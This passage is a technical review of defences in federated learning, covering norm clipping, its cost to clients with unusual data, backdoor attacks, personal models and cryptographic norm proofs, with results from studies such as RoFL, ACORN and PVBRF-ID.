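up to a constant factor, and that no better general guarantee is possible. Smaller steps and longer training don't remove this error.

The proof that the error is unavoidable uses a problem of the same form as the nine-and-one example, with a common loss and a rare loss that have different minima. The result also applies to federated learning if clients, rather than examples, are sampled at random and each takes one step using its exact gradient. In the nine-and-one example, $\sigma$ is 3. With clipping at 1, the model settles where the true gradient has size 0.89, and with clipping at 5, it settles where the size is 0.44.

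The bias arises only when the unusual clients are on one side. With eight clients at 0, one at 10 and one at −10, the two clipped gradients cancel and the model settles at 0, the same as without clipping. Clipping may therefore do little harm to a population with a few unusual clients in every direction, but it is a greater risk to a minority that shares a language or a type of handwriting.

In a 2021 analysis of clipping, Zhang and colleagues separated two sources of bias in federated averaging. The first is the randomness of the batches each client uses, and this bias disappears if clients compute exact gradients. The second is the differences between clients, and this bias remains even with exact gradients. The second bias depends on the factor by which the server shortens each update, and it is zero when that factor is the same for every client. If all ten updates have norm 4 and the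 limit is 2, the server halves them all, which is equivalent to halving its learning rate. If nine have norm 2 and one has norm 4, the server halves only the larger update, and that client's share of the average falls from 10% to about 5%.

Clipping can also reduce a bias that long local training causes. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three clients whose losses are $(x-4)^2/2$, $(2x-1)^2/2$ and $(6x+1)^2/2$, which have their lowest sum at 0. If each client trains until it reaches its own minimum, plain averaging settles at 13/9, because the first client's minimum is far away and its update is long. Clipping updates at 1 brings the result down to 2/3. With a single local step, plain averaging settles at 0 and clipping moves the result to 1/2. Clipping can therefore help when an update is long only because the client trained for longer, but it does harm when the update is long because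 the client's loss is steep.

### Why large clients lose more

An update is the sum of a client's local steps, so clients that take more steps tend to send longer updates. With the same batch size and number of passes, a client with 600 examples takes ten times as many steps as one with 60. If the smaller client's update has norm 1, the larger client's would have norm 10 if all steps were equally long and pointed the same way, or about 3.2 if they were equally long and at right angles. A clipping limit of 2 would leave the smaller client's update unchanged and cut the larger one's to between 20% and 63% of its length. The percentage is probably towards the upper end of that range, because steps shrink as a client fits its own data.

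Weighting by dataset size partly makes up for this, but it brings back the problem of clients that lie about how much data they have. The server can instead ask every client for the same number of steps, but a client with a lot of data then uses only part of it in each round.

Unusual data can make a client's update larger even when all clients take the same number of steps, because the shared model fits those data badly and must change more to fit them. Koloskova and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which underrepresented classes had larger gradients, so clipping affected them more.

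### What clipping costs on average

Zhang and colleagues measured how much clipping reduces accuracy when there is no attacker. They trained two image networks with a tight limit, half the average norm of honest updates. In the tests on handwritten digits, each client had 500 images. Clipping lowered the accuracy of the older network, AlexNet, by 0.2 points when every client had an even mix of digits, and by 3.6 points when two digits made up most of each client's images. The newer ResNet-18 lost 0.1 points or less in both cases.

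On CIFAR-10, AlexNet lost 4.8 points with similar clients and 7.3 with clients labelled heterogeneous, while ResNet-18 lost 0.5 and 1.6. This comparison is limited evidence about unusual data because, according to the paper, the heterogeneous clients had the same even mix of classes as the others, but with 50 images each instead of 500.

Clipping did more harm when the norms of clients' updates varied more. ResNet-18 updates had similar norms across clients, so the server shortened them all by similar factors, while AlexNet's varied more. Choosing a different network may therefore reduce the harm, though Zhang and colleagues found that added noise harmed large, deep networks more.

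A limit that fits most honest updates in a trial run can shorten more of them than intended in later runs. *Fairis* (2026), a defence against clients that try to make a model treat groups unequally, sets its limit at the 90th percentile of honest norms in a run without attackers. This would be expected to shorten 10% of honest updates, but in the experiments it shortened between 9.0% and 30.6%, depending on the rule for combining updates, with a median of 12.5%. The paper calls this a mild constraint, which is fair if different clients exceed the limit each round, but if the same clients always exceed it, they are affected much more than these overall percentages suggest.

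Lycklama and colleagues found that very tight limits slow training for everyone. Average accuracy would reveal this problem, but it is a poor way to detect a limit that harms only a few clients.

### Ten oilfield sites

Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026), in *PVBRF-ID*, measured how a norm bound treats typical and unusual participants. Their system trains a network-attack detector across an oil company's scattered sites, using cryptography to check updates without showing them to either of its two servers. The servers compute a reference update by training on 1,500 clean records. They accept a site's update if its norm is at most a chosen multiple of the reference update's norm and its cosine similarity to the reference update is at least −0.3. The cosine condition rules out only updates that point clearly the other way.

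Aljumaily and colleagues simulated ten sites by dividing a public collection of network traffic among them with a Dirichlet split of $\alpha = 0.5$. The 15 classes of traffic were normal traffic and 14 kinds of attack. Each site held between 6,572 and 38,532 records, of which 14% to 95% were attacks. Every site took 30 training steps per round, so differences in norm came from the data and not from the number of steps. Training lasted 30 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

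Their main measure was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts a rare attack as much as a common one. A class's F1 score combines the share of the model's detections of that class that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Plain federated averaging scored 0.706, against 0.536 for sites that trained alone. The gain was greatest for attacks that a site had rarely seen. For example, the share of password attacks found rose from 38% to 61%, so the sites benefited from one another's unusual data.

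The table shows the effects of different norm bounds when there was no attack. Typical sites are the third of sites whose class mix was closest to that of the reference set, and atypical sites are the third whose mix was furthest from it.

| Norm bound, as a multiple of the reference norm | Honest updates rejected | Typical sites accepted | Atypical sites accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
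| 1.5 | 43.5% | 82.4% | 33.7% | 0.688 |
| 2.5 | 9.2% | 95.8% | 86.0% | 0.703 |
| 3.5 | 0.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 0.708 |
| 5.0 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 0.708 |
| Multi-Krum, for comparison | 30.0% | 93.5% | 40.7% | 0.690 |

With the tightest bound, the server rejected the atypical sites about two-thirds of the time. Macro-F1 fell by only 0.02, so someone monitoring that score alone would hardly notice. Multi-Krum always dropped three of the ten updates in these tests, usually those from atypical sites. The system also publishes whether it accepted each site, so a tight bound reveals which sites have unusual traffic.

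The right bound was hard to predict from early training. Aljumaily and colleagues measured the norms of honest updates during the first six rounds of one run. The median was 1.22 times the reference norm and the largest was 2.07 times. A bound of 2.5 times was above all of these norms, but it led to the rejection of 9.2% of honest updates over the full set of runs. The direction test can explain little of this, since total rejections were below 1% with looser bounds. Honest norms probably grew relative to the reference norm later in training, or varied between seeds.

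Rejecting honest updates also gives attackers a larger share of the average. If two of ten sites are malicious and the server accepts all ten updates, a bound of 1.5 lets the attackers move the average by at most 0.30 reference norms per round. If the server rejects 43.5% of the eight honest updates, that limit rises to 0.46. This is still less than the 0.70 possible with a bound of 3.5 when the server accepts all ten.

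### What the looser bound lets through

Aljumaily and colleagues chose a threshold of 3.5, which is fair to atypical sites but also lets attackers send large updates. It was enough against two malicious sites that reversed their updates and made them four times as long. That attack cut macro-F1 to 0.09 under plain averaging, while a norm bound without the direction test kept it at 0.69.

The norm bound gave almost no protection against attackers who knew the limit. They sent updates just within it, in a direction that raised the model's error. With two attackers, macro-F1 was 0.39 under plain averaging and 0.40 with the norm bound alone. With three attackers, it was 0.05 under plain averaging and 0.04 with the bound. Three attackers can outweigh seven honest sites because updates at 95% of the limit can together move the average by 1.0 reference norm per round, while seven honest updates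 of typical length can move it by at most about 0.85.

Adding the direction test raised the scores to 0.65 and 0.57. When the servers also clipped accepted updates at the reference norm, macro-F1 with three attackers reached 0.64. Three attackers could then move the average by no more than 0.3 reference norms. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test this clipping without the direction test, so it is unclear how much the clipping helps on its own. Multi-Krum did best, at 0.69, but it was tested against an attack designed for the other system.

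With a stricter direction test, which required a cosine similarity of at least 0, the servers rejected 16.5% of honest updates without an attack, and about a third in the last ten rounds. The choice of reference mattered more. When the servers compared updates with the previous round's average instead of with their own update, two attackers gained control of that average, the servers rejected 85% of honest updates, and macro-F1 fell to 0.01.

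In the backdoor tests, two sites trained the model to classify attack traffic as normal when it carried a certain pattern. They sent their updates either at the original length or at three times that length.

| Defence | Success, original length | Success, tripled | Macro-F1, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound of 3.5 and direction test | 100% | 87% | 0.708 |
| The same, with clipping at the reference norm | 99% | 5% | 0.697 |
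| The same, with noise and a limit on each parameter | 15% | 0.2% | 0.680 |
| Trimmed mean | 5% | 6% | 0.690 |
| Multi-Krum | 40% | 0.4% | 0.690 |

Clipping at the reference norm seems to have stopped the tripled backdoor while lowering macro-F1 by 0.011. But clipping alone can't explain why the tripled version failed while the original succeeded. Once clipped, an accepted tripled update points in the same direction as the clipped original and is at least as long. Probably the bound of 3.5 rejected many tripled updates and clipping weakened the few that got through, so an attacker would have done better not to enlarge its update.

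Clipping also shortened more than half of the honest updates in the early rounds, because they were longer than the reference norm. It still did less harm than rejecting updates above 1.5, which caused a drop of 0.02. Unlike rejection, clipping lets the affected sites keep some influence in every round.

In the third row of the table, the servers needed more than a norm bound to stop the unenlarged backdoor. They added noise and limited how far the average could change each parameter, relative to their own update. Doubling the noise lowered the success rate to 9% but cut macro-F1 to 0.615. The trimmed mean did better on both measures. Multi-Krum's 40% is an average over ten seeds, and the backdoor succeeded completely with five of them and hardly at all with the other five.

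The study used one public dataset and ten simulated sites, which is a narrow basis for choosing a bound elsewhere. The researchers also tuned the bound on one of the ten seeds they later used for evaluation. Acceptance rates measure harm only indirectly, and the study doesn't report accuracy for each site, so it doesn't show how much worse the detector worked for the sites that the tight bound rejected.

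### Who gets falsely accused

In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that outlier detectors flagged honest clients as malicious more often when the clients' updates were longer and varied more from round to round. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with $\alpha = 0.3$, and ten took part in each round. One client planted a backdoor with a pattern of pixels, and its updates were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients.

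In that experiment, a limit low enough to affect the attacker would have affected most of the honest clients first. This is partly because the attack did not enlarge the update. Length would have been a much better clue to model replacement, in which the attacker scales up the update.

Tests of direction have a similar problem. Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, point out that these tests flag clients whose models overfit to a few features, as a backdoor attacker's model tends to. An honest client with only a few kinds of data may overfit in the same way. In their experiments, backdoors succeeded less often on average when clients differed more, but the results were much less predictable. Heterogeneity may therefore make attacks harder while also making attackers harder to distinguish from honest clients.

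Wang and colleagues tested what happens to honest clients with rare images when the server selects updates by their distance from one another. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, they gave pictures of Southwest Airlines planes to the attacker and to ten of the 200 clients. Krum never selected an update from any of those ten. Multi-Krum occasionally selected their updates, but only in rounds where several of them took part.

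In a second experiment, 90 clients held equal random shares of CIFAR-10, so their data were alike. One honest client also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of planes from another airline, WOW. Its ordinary share was about 556 pictures, so the WOW planes made up just over half of its data. The attacker took part in 50 consecutive rounds.

Wang and colleagues divided the lowest client accuracy by the highest, so the ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client. With Krum, the backdoor failed, but the server also rejected the client with the WOW planes, and the model classified those planes badly. With no defence, the ratio was higher but the backdoor succeeded. If a model is 80% accurate on ordinary pictures and gets every WOW plane wrong, that client's accuracy is about 39% and the ratio is about 0.49. But accuracy averaged over all 90 clients would fall by less than half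 a percentage point.

These two experiments tested selection by distance, which excludes a client altogether, whereas clipping would have let the same clients contribute at reduced strength. Wang and colleagues also tested added noise, which is often combined with clipping. As they increased the noise, accuracy fell more on the Southwest planes than on ordinary planes or on the test set as a whole.

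*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that detection of rare classes collapsed when the server combined noisy updates by taking the median of each parameter. All clients had similar data, and the paper predicts a worse effect when clients' data differ. The experiments covered only one dataset and one robust aggregation rule.

The same paper recommends measures that separate the harm a defence does from the difficulty of learning from few examples. The results of Aljumaily and colleagues show why this is necessary. Their system found only 10% of fingerprinting attacks, a rare class in which an intruder probes what software a machine runs. The defence caused little, if any, of this low detection rate, since plain averaging found 11% and a model trained on all the data in one place found 10%.

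### Giving badly served clients more weight

A server can try to make accuracy more even across clients by giving more weight to those with high losses. Attackers can exploit this, since a client with wrong labels also has a high loss. In *Ditto*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested TERM, a training method that emphasises high losses. Without an attack, TERM was about as accurate as plain averaging on Fashion-MNIST and on handwritten characters, and the spread of accuracy across clients barely changed. When 20% of clients had random labels, TERM was 14 to 15 points less accurate than plain averaging on both datasets.

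Attackers can also manipulate weights based on a client's own fairness score. FairFed, a method that predates *Fairis*, gives more weight to clients whose score is close to that of the whole system. *Fairis* proves that an attacker can match the overall score and gain weight while its model still treats groups unequally.

Li and colleagues also compared several defences on the average accuracy of honest clients and on how much accuracy varied between them. The comparison included clipping and a filter that was given the expected number of attackers and removed the longest updates. No defence did well on both measures. Some raised average accuracy but widened the differences between clients, and others failed to protect the model when clients were heterogeneous.

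### Personal models

*Ditto* is Li and colleagues' own remedy. The clients train a shared model as usual, and each client $k$ also keeps a personal model $v_k$, which minimises

$$F_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v_k - w\|^2 .$$

$F_k$ is the client's own loss and $w$ is the shared model. A large $\lambda$ keeps the personal model close to the shared one, and the client learns alone when $\lambda = 0$.

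In the nine-and-one example, clipping at 1 moved the shared model from 1 to 1/9 and raised the tenth client's loss from 40.5 to 48.9. With $\lambda = 1$, the tenth client's personal model is halfway between its own optimum and the shared model, and its loss is 10.1 without clipping and 12.2 with it. The personal model therefore lowers the client's loss in both cases, and clipping adds 2.1 to that loss instead of 8.4.

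Real clients have too little data to train accurate models on their own. On handwritten characters with no attack, models that clients trained alone had a mean accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 80.4% for the shared model and 83.4% for the personal models. Accuracy also varied most across clients when they trained alone, with a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with 11 for the shared model and 9 for the personal models.

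Personal models also limited the damage from model replacement, and they worked better when the server clipped updates too:

| Honest clients' accuracy, handwritten characters | 10% of clients malicious | 20% of clients malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no defence | 51.7% | 36.4% |
| Shared model, clipping | 79.5% | 6.1% |
| Personal models | 69.5% | 65.0% |
| Personal models, with clipping | 81.3% | 67.2% |

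Clipping almost fully protected the shared model against the smaller group of attackers but failed completely against the larger one. Even with the larger group, the personal models kept most of their accuracy, because each client's model could differ from the ruined shared model.

How far a client should move depends on things it may not know. Li and colleagues derived the best $\lambda$ for a simple problem in which each of $K$ clients estimates a single number from $n$ noisy observations:

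$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma^2/n}{\tau^2 + K_a\,\dfrac{\tau_a^2-\tau^2}{K(K-1)}} .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across honest clients, and $\tau_a^2$ is the larger variance of the values of the $K_a$ malicious clients. In this problem, the best $\lambda$ depends more on how much honest clients differ than on the attack. With $\sigma^2/n = 1$, $\tau^2 = 1$ and no attackers, the best $\lambda$ is 1. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and their values have 100 times the variance, it falls only to 0.83. If the honest clients' variance quadruples instead, it falls to 0.25.

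In the experiments, clients chose $\lambda$ by testing on some of their own data, and Li and colleagues assumed that each client could tell whether it was facing a strong attack. This assumption is optimistic, especially for a backdoor, which leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. They did not test backdoors, which they left for future work.

### A personal model can inherit a backdoor

In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of personal model against a backdoor. All clients shared the early layers of the network, and each kept its own final layers. The clients were four simulated airlines, which trained the model to predict how many flights an engine had left and whether it was developing a fault. Two airlines had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types.

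When honest clients' data differed, plain averaging did no better than each client training alone. Letting each client keep its own private final layers closed about 70% of the gap to a model trained on all the data, while giving clients different weights in the average closed about 10%.

Keeping the final layers private did not protect honest clients from a malicious airline. The attacker trained the model to report a failing engine as healthy when one temperature reading was unusually low. This succeeded 95% of the time with plain averaging. With private final layers, it succeeded 63% of the time on honest clients' models and 62% on the attacker's own. The average for honest clients ranged from 14% to 100% across the five runs. Mitra and colleagues explain that the backdoor was in the shared layers, so each honest client's final layers worked from corrupted information. They attribute the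 drop from 95% to the choice, in some runs, of an early version of the model in which the backdoor had not fully formed.

Using Krum to combine the shared layers cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%. The average prediction error rose from 15.8 to 17.6 flights, because Krum keeps one client's update per round and discards the other three. On harder data, from engines that flew under six sets of conditions, the backdoor still succeeded 15% of the time. Mitra and colleagues did not test clipping, and they used four to six clients, so their results apply to small groups of organisations. The experiment does show that a model can be well suited to a client's own data and still contain the attacker's backdoor.

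*Ditto* may do somewhat better in this respect because it lets every parameter of the personal model differ from the shared model. But a client with none of the targeted inputs has no data that would train the backdoor out of its personal model.

### Separate limits, and tests that ignore length

The server could also set a separate norm bound for each group of similar clients. Suppose 90 clients in a round send updates of norm 2 and ten unusual clients send updates of norm 6. If the server clips every update to 1.5 times the median norm, the limit is 3 and the unusual updates are halved. With separate limits of 3 and 9, the server leaves every honest update intact.

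An attacker would then have good reason to join the smaller group, where it could send an update of norm 9 and have three times the influence it would have in the larger group. A small group is also easier to take over. Ten attackers who joined the ten unusual clients would be only 9% of the round but half of that group, and could raise its median as far as they liked. The server also has to assign clients to groups without seeing their data. If it relies on what clients report or on the updates they send, attackers can choose their group.

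Li and colleagues' detector *Coward* tests clients' models for a planted backdoor rather than comparing the lengths of their updates. The server plants this harmless backdoor in the shared model, using images unrelated to the task, and checks whether it survives each client's training. A new backdoor tends to suppress an earlier one, so the server suspects clients whose models have lost the planted one. An honest client with unusual data should leave it largely intact, however long the client's update is. An earlier detector of this type looked for clients that preserved the planted backdoor, and it often flagged honest clients because neural networks can be confident about unfamiliar images without good reason. With *Coward*, such confidence counts in a client's favour. However, the server has to alter the model it sends out and inspect each client's model individually, and secure aggregation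 prevents that inspection.

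## Can a norm bound be enforced on updates the server cannot read?

Secure aggregation prevents the server from measuring or clipping any single update, and the server can't trust a malicious client to clip its own.

Removing secure aggregation would solve this problem but expose honest clients. In their oilfield simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues tested how much an attacker could learn from each site's unencrypted update. The attacker's estimates of each site's traffic mix had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. Given three guesses at a site's most over-represented class, the attacker was right 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Whoever runs the server could therefore learn which attacks each site suffers.

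A client can prove cryptographically that its update is within the norm bound without revealing the update. Norm bounds suit such proofs because each norm depends on only one client's update. To take a median, the server would have to sort hidden values from different clients for every parameter, and Multi-Krum needs the distance between every pair of hidden updates. Lycklama and colleagues consider such rules too computationally demanding under encryption because they would require general-purpose secure computation. Checking an update's direction against a fixed reference update is easier because it also involves only one client at a time.

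### How a client proves its norm

RoFL, the system that Lycklama and colleagues built, adds norm proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. It uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The server can't read the number inside, and the client can't change it after handing it over. To commit to an entry $w$ of its update, the client picks a secret random number $r$ and sends $g^w h^r$. Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which powers are easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly recover a large exponent from the result. The server can combine commitments without opening them:

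$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1}\cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}\,h^{r_1+r_2}.$$

The product is a commitment to the sum, which is all the server needs. A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the limit $B$. Each client trains, clips its update and rounds every entry to a small integer, for example one of 8 bits.
2. The client sends a commitment to every entry.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the committed update is within the limit and reveals nothing else about it.
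4. The server checks the proofs and discards any update whose proof fails.
5. The server multiplies the remaining commitments. Secure aggregation gives it the sum of the random numbers but no single one, and with that sum it removes the power of $h$. What remains is $g$ raised to the sum of the updates, and the server can recover this exponent because it is small.

For an L-infinity limit, the proof in step 3 is a range proof for each entry. A whole number lies between 0 and 255 exactly when it can be written with eight binary digits. The client can therefore prove the range by showing that the number has eight hidden digits and that each digit $d$ satisfies $d(d-1)=0$, which is true only of 0 and 1. RoFL uses the Bulletproofs proof system, which merges the range proofs for all entries into one short proof.

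An L2 limit takes more work. The client also has to commit to the square of each entry and prove that the squares add up to less than $B^2$. That proof isn't enough by itself, because the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a large number $q$. If $q$ were 101 and the limit were 3, an entry of 45 would have the square 2,025, which leaves a remainder of 5 and would pass as less than 9. An L2 proof therefore has to include an L-infinity proof, which shows that every entry is small enough for the sum of squares to stay below $q$.

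A client can also cheat by using random numbers that don't match the ones it shared for secure aggregation, which would corrupt the sum. To detect this, RoFL makes clients also send $g^r$, and the server compares the product of these values with the sum it received. If they don't match, the server abandons the round and tries again with other clients.

### What the proofs cost

For an update with 262,000 entries, Lycklama and colleagues measured 157 seconds of client time for an L2 proof and 154 for an L-infinity proof on a machine with 16 virtual processors, and 514 and 477 seconds on a machine with two. The two limits differ more in bandwidth, since the client uploads 75 MB for L2 and 51 MB for L-infinity. The unencrypted update takes about 1 MB. The server needs about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs, so 1,000 clients would take one such machine more than five hours.

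The commitments and the extra values that show they are well formed take up most of the bandwidth. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system, produces proofs of only 192 bytes, but a client would need about ten minutes to compute one for an update with 8,192 entries, compared with 5.5 seconds in RoFL.

Checking only a random sample of the entries makes L-infinity proofs much faster. For 262,000 entries, sampling cut client time from 154 seconds to 9. The server picks the sample after the client has committed to its update, so the client can't hide large entries outside the sample. If at least 0.5% of the entries exceed the limit, a sample of about 3,700 misses all of them less than once in 100 million times. But an attacker who exceeds the limit in a single entry would escape such a sample about 99% of the time. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) make this objection to another system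 that samples, pointing out that one very large entry can be enough to corrupt a model.

Sampling doesn't work for L2 limits, because one unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. To enforce L2 limits, Lycklama and colleagues train the model in a smaller random subspace, which preserves the L2 norm and leaves fewer numbers to send. For a CIFAR-10 model with 273,000 parameters, this reduced the update to 40,000 numbers. A round then took 208 seconds instead of an estimated 2,250, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

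### One commitment for the whole update

Bell and colleagues removed most of the extra bandwidth by committing to the entire update at once, with a single value of 256 bits. They also replaced the binary digits in the range proof. An integer $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$ exactly when

$$4x(t-1-x)+1 \ge 0 .$$

The left side always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every positive number with that remainder is the sum of three squares. A client can therefore prove that $x$ is in range by showing that it knows three squares that add up to the left side. With $t = 8$ and $x = 3$, the left side is 49, which equals $36+9+4$. With $x = 9$, it is −71, which no sum of squares can equal. The client also has to prove that none of these numbers is large enough to wrap around, but a much rougher proof is enough for that.

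Both groups tested L2 proofs on the same four training tasks. The times below are for one round, in seconds:

| Model | Parameters | RoFL, no norm proof | RoFL, L2 proof | ACORN, no norm proof | ACORN, L2 proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19,000 | 2 | 131 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 62,000 | 2 | 280 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 273,000 | 21 | 2,250 | 20.9 | 100 |
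| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 881 | 5,623 | 285 | 520 |

The table overstates ACORN's speed advantage over RoFL. ACORN's times cover one client's training and proofs, while RoFL's come from a test with 48 clients and a server, and the L2 times for the two larger models are extrapolations. Bell and colleagues themselves say the two systems need comparable amounts of computation. But ACORN clearly uses less bandwidth. Compared with secure aggregation alone, L2 proofs multiplied traffic by 36 or 37 in RoFL and by at most 1.05 in ACORN.

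Computation is still a burden on phones. Proving an L-infinity limit on 262,000 entries took a laptop 76 seconds in total, and a Pixel 6 Pro phone was about three times slower. The server took 131 seconds to check the proofs of 500 clients at that size and ran out of memory at twice the size.

### When a client cheats

The version of ACORN that Bell and colleagues tested can detect an invalid update but can't remove it, so the server has to abandon the round. An attacker who can no longer plant a backdoor can therefore still stop training by sending invalid updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.01% a realistic share of malicious clients. At that share, about 5% of rounds with 500 clients would include at least one malicious client, and at 1% almost all would.

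*EIFFeL* (2021) removes invalid updates and can enforce any check on a single update, not just a norm bound. Each client splits its update into pieces for the other clients, who verify it together, so the method works only if the share of malicious clients is limited. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, each round of training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds, and the classifier was as accurate as one trained without an attack. But the traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. According to Bell and colleagues, each of 100 clients must send 94 MB for an update with 10,000 entries, compared with 31 KB unencrypted.

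*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) provides the same protection against cheating with much less traffic. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and sends pieces of the key to a committee of about 500 clients. The server checks the norm proofs and drops the clients that fail. The committee members then add up the pieces from the remaining clients and return only the totals, so the server can decrypt the sum but no single update.

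A client computes for 15 seconds and sends 660 KB for an update with about 16,000 entries, the largest tested. In simulations with 1,000 clients, a whole aggregation took 37 to 55 seconds, most of it spent waiting for slow clients. Ma and colleagues estimate at least 203 seconds for a version of ACORN that also removes cheaters, because it needs nine or more message rounds instead of three.

The benchmarks restrict every entry to a whole number between −6 and 6, so the sum over up to 5,000 clients fits into 16 bits. They measure speed and don't show how accurate a model would be after such coarse rounding.

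Ma and colleagues also question the privacy claims of earlier systems. RoFL and ACORN are meant to protect clients even from a server that breaks the rules, but neither paper formally proves this once norm proofs are part of the protocol, and the usual proof method doesn't work in that case. Armadillo guarantees privacy only if the server follows the protocol.

### Splitting the update between two servers

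Norm checks have much less overhead with two servers that don't share what they receive. The client splits each entry $u$ into a random number $s$ and the difference $u - s$, and sends one to each server. Either number alone looks random. Each server adds up what it receives from all clients, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

To check a norm, the servers have to square numbers that neither of them knows. They can do this with the help of a random vector $a$, which they also hold in two parts along with its squared norm. They reveal only the difference $e = u - a$, which looks random too, and use the identity

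$$\|u\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2\langle e,a\rangle + \|a\|^2 .$$

The angle brackets mean the sum of the products of matching entries. For a single entry $u = 3$ with $a = 10$, the difference is −7, and the right side is $49 - 140 + 100 = 9$, which equals $u^2$. Each server can compute its part of the right side alone, so the squared norm also stays split between them. They then compare it with the limit and learn only whether the update passes.

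Prio, an early system with two servers, had clients prove that their submissions were valid. Its successor Prio+ instead limits the number of bits a client can send, so that three bits allow values up to 7. This adds almost no overhead but limits only individual entries. *ELSA* (Rathee, Shen and colleagues, 2023) added an L2 check and let clients supply the random values it needs, which the servers then verify.

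ELSA keeps updates private even if one of its two servers breaks the protocol. A client can predict every message the servers should exchange about its update, so it sends each server a short fingerprint of those messages. The honest server stops processing the update if the actual messages don't match. This protection adds 7 to 25% to the running time. It doesn't guarantee a correct result, so a dishonest server could still let a poisoned update through. *AlphaFL* (2025) extends the protection against malicious servers and uses less communication than ELSA, but takes 25 to 79% longer.

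Rathee and colleagues found that ELSA was up to 8 times faster than Prio in a test of limits on single entries of an update. They also found it 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL, though they took RoFL's times from its paper because they could not run its code. Differences in hardware are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

PVBRF-ID, the oilfield system, places its two servers in separate organisations, such as the company's security centre and a contractor. The servers publish their decisions to accept or reject each site, along with commitments that let a site verify that its accepted update is in the total. The published data don't prove that the decisions were correct.

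With ten sites and a model of 2,319 parameters, Aljumaily and colleagues report 1.72 MiB of traffic per round, 19.4 times that of plain averaging. The uploads alone are eight times as large, because each 4-byte number becomes two 16-byte numbers. The total is partly an estimate, since they simulated the secure comparison, the range proofs and the source of random material instead of building them. Clipping inside the protocol would raise the total to about 27 times the traffic of plain averaging.

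This system keeps updates private only if no attacker sees both servers' numbers. An attacker who saw one server's numbers guessed a site's traffic no better than chance, but an attacker who saw both guessed as well as with unencrypted updates.

| System | Servers | What privacy requires | Response to an invalid norm | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 1 | Enough honest clients | Discards the update | 818,000 parameters |
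| ACORN, tested version | 1 | Enough honest clients | Abandons the round | 818,000 parameters |
| Armadillo | 1 | Server follows the protocol, enough honest clients | Removes the client | About 16,000 entries |
| ELSA | 2 | One honest server | Rejects the update | Shakespeare text model, as in RoFL |
| PVBRF-ID | 2 | Both servers follow the protocol and don't collude | Rejects the update | 2,319 parameters |

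### What a yes or no reveals

Even a single accept-or-reject bit per round can reveal something about a client. With PVBRF-ID's bound at 1.5 times the reference norm, the number of times the servers accepted a site had a −0.52 correlation with how unusual its traffic was. At 3.5 times the reference norm, the correlation was −0.01. If a client's norm stayed the same and the servers could choose a new bound each round, ten rounds would be enough to narrow the norm to a thousandth of its possible range.

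If the server announces the limit in advance and honest clients clip their updates to fit, the norm test reveals nothing about their data because their proofs always pass, as in RoFL. Lycklama and colleagues also propose a median-based limit, which relies on norms that clients report. They think this affects privacy only marginally, though it reveals more than a yes or no. The single noisy bit that Andrew and colleagues use would reveal less.

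### Use in practice

None of these papers names a deployed federated learning system that checks the norms of hidden updates. Bell and colleagues, most of them at Google, cite large deployments of secure aggregation for predictive typing and text selection, but report no norm proofs in them. Rathee and colleagues list working systems that divide trust between servers, including those for Firefox usage statistics and COVID-19 exposure notification analytics, but these collect statistics and don't train a shared model.

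Designs with two servers require less computation but are harder to organise. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that they had struggled to set up independent servers, even with an outside non-profit running one of them. Ma and colleagues say that a company running both servers can rarely keep them truly isolated. Most operators therefore have a single server, where norm proofs require the most computation from clients.

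## Do the defences work without a central server, or when training language models?

In peer-to-peer training, each client sends its update to a few neighbours, averages the updates it receives with its own, and continues from the result. No server sets a norm limit or applies it to every client, so each client has to protect itself using only the updates its neighbours send.

Without a server, an attacker's influence depends on its place in the network. If every client gives equal weight to itself and each neighbour, a client's long-run weight after repeated averaging is proportional to its number of neighbours plus one. In a network of 60 clients with 19.2 neighbours on average, a client with 40 neighbours has a weight of 3.4%, twice what it would have with a server. A single clipping limit also protects clients unequally. With a limit of $B$, one malicious neighbour can move a client's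 average by up to $B/3$ if the client has two neighbours, but only $B/13$ if it has 12.

### One limit for neighbours and another for oneself

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) simulated 60 clients that learned to recognise handwritten digits. In most tests, three clients were malicious. These clients added a trigger to half of their data and multiplied their updates by ten. While the models were 90 to 93% accurate, the backdoor succeeded about twice as often when the attackers were the best-connected clients as when they were placed randomly. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked well wherever the attackers were. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable.

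The researchers then doubled the number of attackers to six and had each client clip every update, including its own, at the same limit. With a limit of 0.05, the models did not learn. At 0.25, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 40%, with a large loss of accuracy. At 0.5 and 1, the backdoor worked almost as well as with no defence. Using a trimmed mean didn't stop the backdoor either.

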